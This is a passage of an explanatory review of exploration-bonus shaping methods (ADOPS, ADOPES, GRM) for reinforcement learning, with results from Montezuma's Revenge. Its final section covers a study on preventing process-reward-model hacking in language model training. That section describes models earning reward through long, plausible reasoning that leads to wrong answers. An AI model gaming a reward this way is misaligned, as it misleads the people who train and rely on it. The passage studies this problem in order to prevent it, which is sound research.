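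The same freedom matters when the agent has not yet learned anything about the task. If both task values are zero for every action, the cap never applies, and the agent keeps all its bonuses. The floor may raise the bonuses for some less novel actions, but novel actions can still have a higher total value. The agent has no later deduction to learn about, so the bonus can guide exploration for as long as it lasts. Once the agent learns that a detour reduces its task reward, the cap limits the bonus for that detour.

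Forbes and colleagues attribute the better results of ADOPS to letting the bonus return depend on the agent's actions. This explanation is plausible, but ADOPS also differs from GRM in avoiding large negative rewards and giving the critic an easier signal to learn. Testing the cap and the floor separately would help show which part of the method matters.

### Introducing the correction gradually

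Small errors in the task critic can have a large effect on the ADOPS reward. Suppose an agent has found no task reward, so V_E and Q_E should both be zero. Let V_I be 2, γV_I′ be 1.8 and the bonus be 1. If the critic estimates Q_E as 0.01, the action appears better than average and keeps its full bonus. If it estimates −0.01, the action appears worse, and ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.21.

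The task rewards in this test were divided by 1,000, so the 100 points for picking up a key became 0.1, and a critic error of 0.01 is equivalent to only ten points. Early in training, when the critics are least accurate, such errors could remove bonuses almost at random.

Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a second version, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Explicit Shaping (ADOPES), which starts with the original bonus and gives the correction more weight as the critics improve. In the first worked case, where ADOPS cuts a bonus of 1 to just under 0.5, ADOPES would give about 0.75 when the correction is at half strength. The guarantee applies only once the correction is at full strength.

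They also tested ADOPES with half the initial bonus. The early success of PIES, whose weight falls gradually from 1 to 0, had suggested that a weight below 1 might suit this game better.

The table summarises the comparisons of average task reward:

| Method | Runs | Compared with plain RND | Compared with PIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, each version | 1 | Never earned any task reward | Lower |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) | No significant difference reported |
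| GRM, unnormalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) | No significant difference reported |
| PIES | 20 | No improvement | n/a |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant | Higher (p = 0.000044) |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) | Higher (p = 0.0000024) |
| ADOPES, half the bonus | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant | Higher (p = 0.000064) |

Forbes and colleagues also report that all three versions of ADOPS improved on GRM and PBIM.

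### How strong the evidence is

The advantage over PIES is convincing for the schedule tested. The p-values are small enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons. With 20 runs in each of these groups, the results also depend much less on a lucky network than those from DoorKey.

The advantage over plain RND is less certain. Three versions of ADOPS were compared with RND, which makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.017 here, and the ADOPES p-value of 0.038 is above that. If PIES and the two versions of GRM also count as comparisons with RND, the threshold falls to 0.008, and GRM's disadvantage with normalisation narrowly misses it too. This correction is strict, and missing the threshold doesn't mean there is no effect, but another set of runs could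 easily lead to a different conclusion.

The RND baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Its bonus had a weight of 1, and the early success of PIES suggests that a smaller weight could work better. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this weight can strongly affect learning and that the best value may change during training. ADOPES with half the bonus should at least be compared with RND with half the bonus, to separate the effect of the correction from that of the lower weight.

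All these results also come from one game and one research group. Montezuma's Revenge has both long episodes and rare rewards, so tests on it cannot show which of the two harms each conversion more. A game with long episodes but frequent rewards would test the exponential deductions without making the agent depend on the bonus. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review repeats the findings but adds no independent test.

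The study measured task reward rather than fixation. Designers ultimately want a higher score, but an agent might reach one by exploring better, by spending less time on worthless novelty, or both. ADOPS may not stop "dancing with skulls", in which RND agents linger near danger after collecting the rewards they have learned to get. If the critic predicts no further task reward, it also predicts no loss from dancing, so the cap doesn't apply. Dancing may delay a reward in an undiscovered room, but ADOPS can protect the agent only from losses its critic has learned to predict.

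Counting the steps agents spend near skulls after collecting the nearby rewards would show whether ADOPS improves scores by reducing this time or in some other way.

### A later version without exponential growth

The same group has since adapted GRM and ADOPS to the training of language models in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026). The language model writes out its reasoning before answering a question, and the task reward is 1 if the answer is correct. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each line of the reasoning. These scores raise the same problem as an exploration bonus, because the language model can gain reward by writing long, plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

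Responses are finite, so the researchers set γ to 1. Deductions then don't grow with delay. Their version of GRM subtracts the average score of the whole response from each line:

F_t = B_t − (average of all B in the response).

The converted scores add up to zero, so each response has the same total as it would have from the task reward alone.

The average includes later lines, so this version gives up part of the future-agnostic condition. This is safe if the training algorithm credits every line with the total for the whole response, but it can fail if the algorithm credits each line only with the rewards that follow. Suppose the first two lines of a four-line response each score 1. If the last two also score 1, the average is 1 and their converted scores are both 0. If the last two score −1 instead, the average is 0 and their converted scores add up to −2. An algorithm that credits lines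 only with later rewards would therefore still push the model towards lines that the process reward model scores highly, whether or not they help it to answer correctly.

The new version of ADOPS needs no critics, so it doesn't depend on their accuracy. It compares complete responses to the same question, so the correctness of each answer and the scores of its lines are already available. This method relies on a predictable next state after each new line and several finished attempts to compare, both of which Montezuma's Revenge lacks.

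The researchers tested GRM and ADOPS on about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 questions, checking which responses to each question had the highest combined reward. With the original scores, 3.2% of all responses were wrong but had the highest combined reward for their question. They made up about 30% of the top-scoring responses. Another 44.8% of all responses were correct but had a lower combined reward than some other response to the same question. An earlier correction called DELTA reduced the share of correct, lower-scoring responses to 0.6% but raised the share of wrong, top-scoring ones to 13.5%. With GRM and ADOPS, both shares were zero.

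For GRM, that result follows from the arithmetic, because the converted scores always cancel. The test shows that the original scores rewarded some wrong answers and that both conversions removed that incentive. It did not involve training a model, so it does not show whether the converted scores would still help a model learn. That needs a separate test, because GRM also preserved the optimal policies in Montezuma's Revenge, yet its agents learned less than those with the original bonus.
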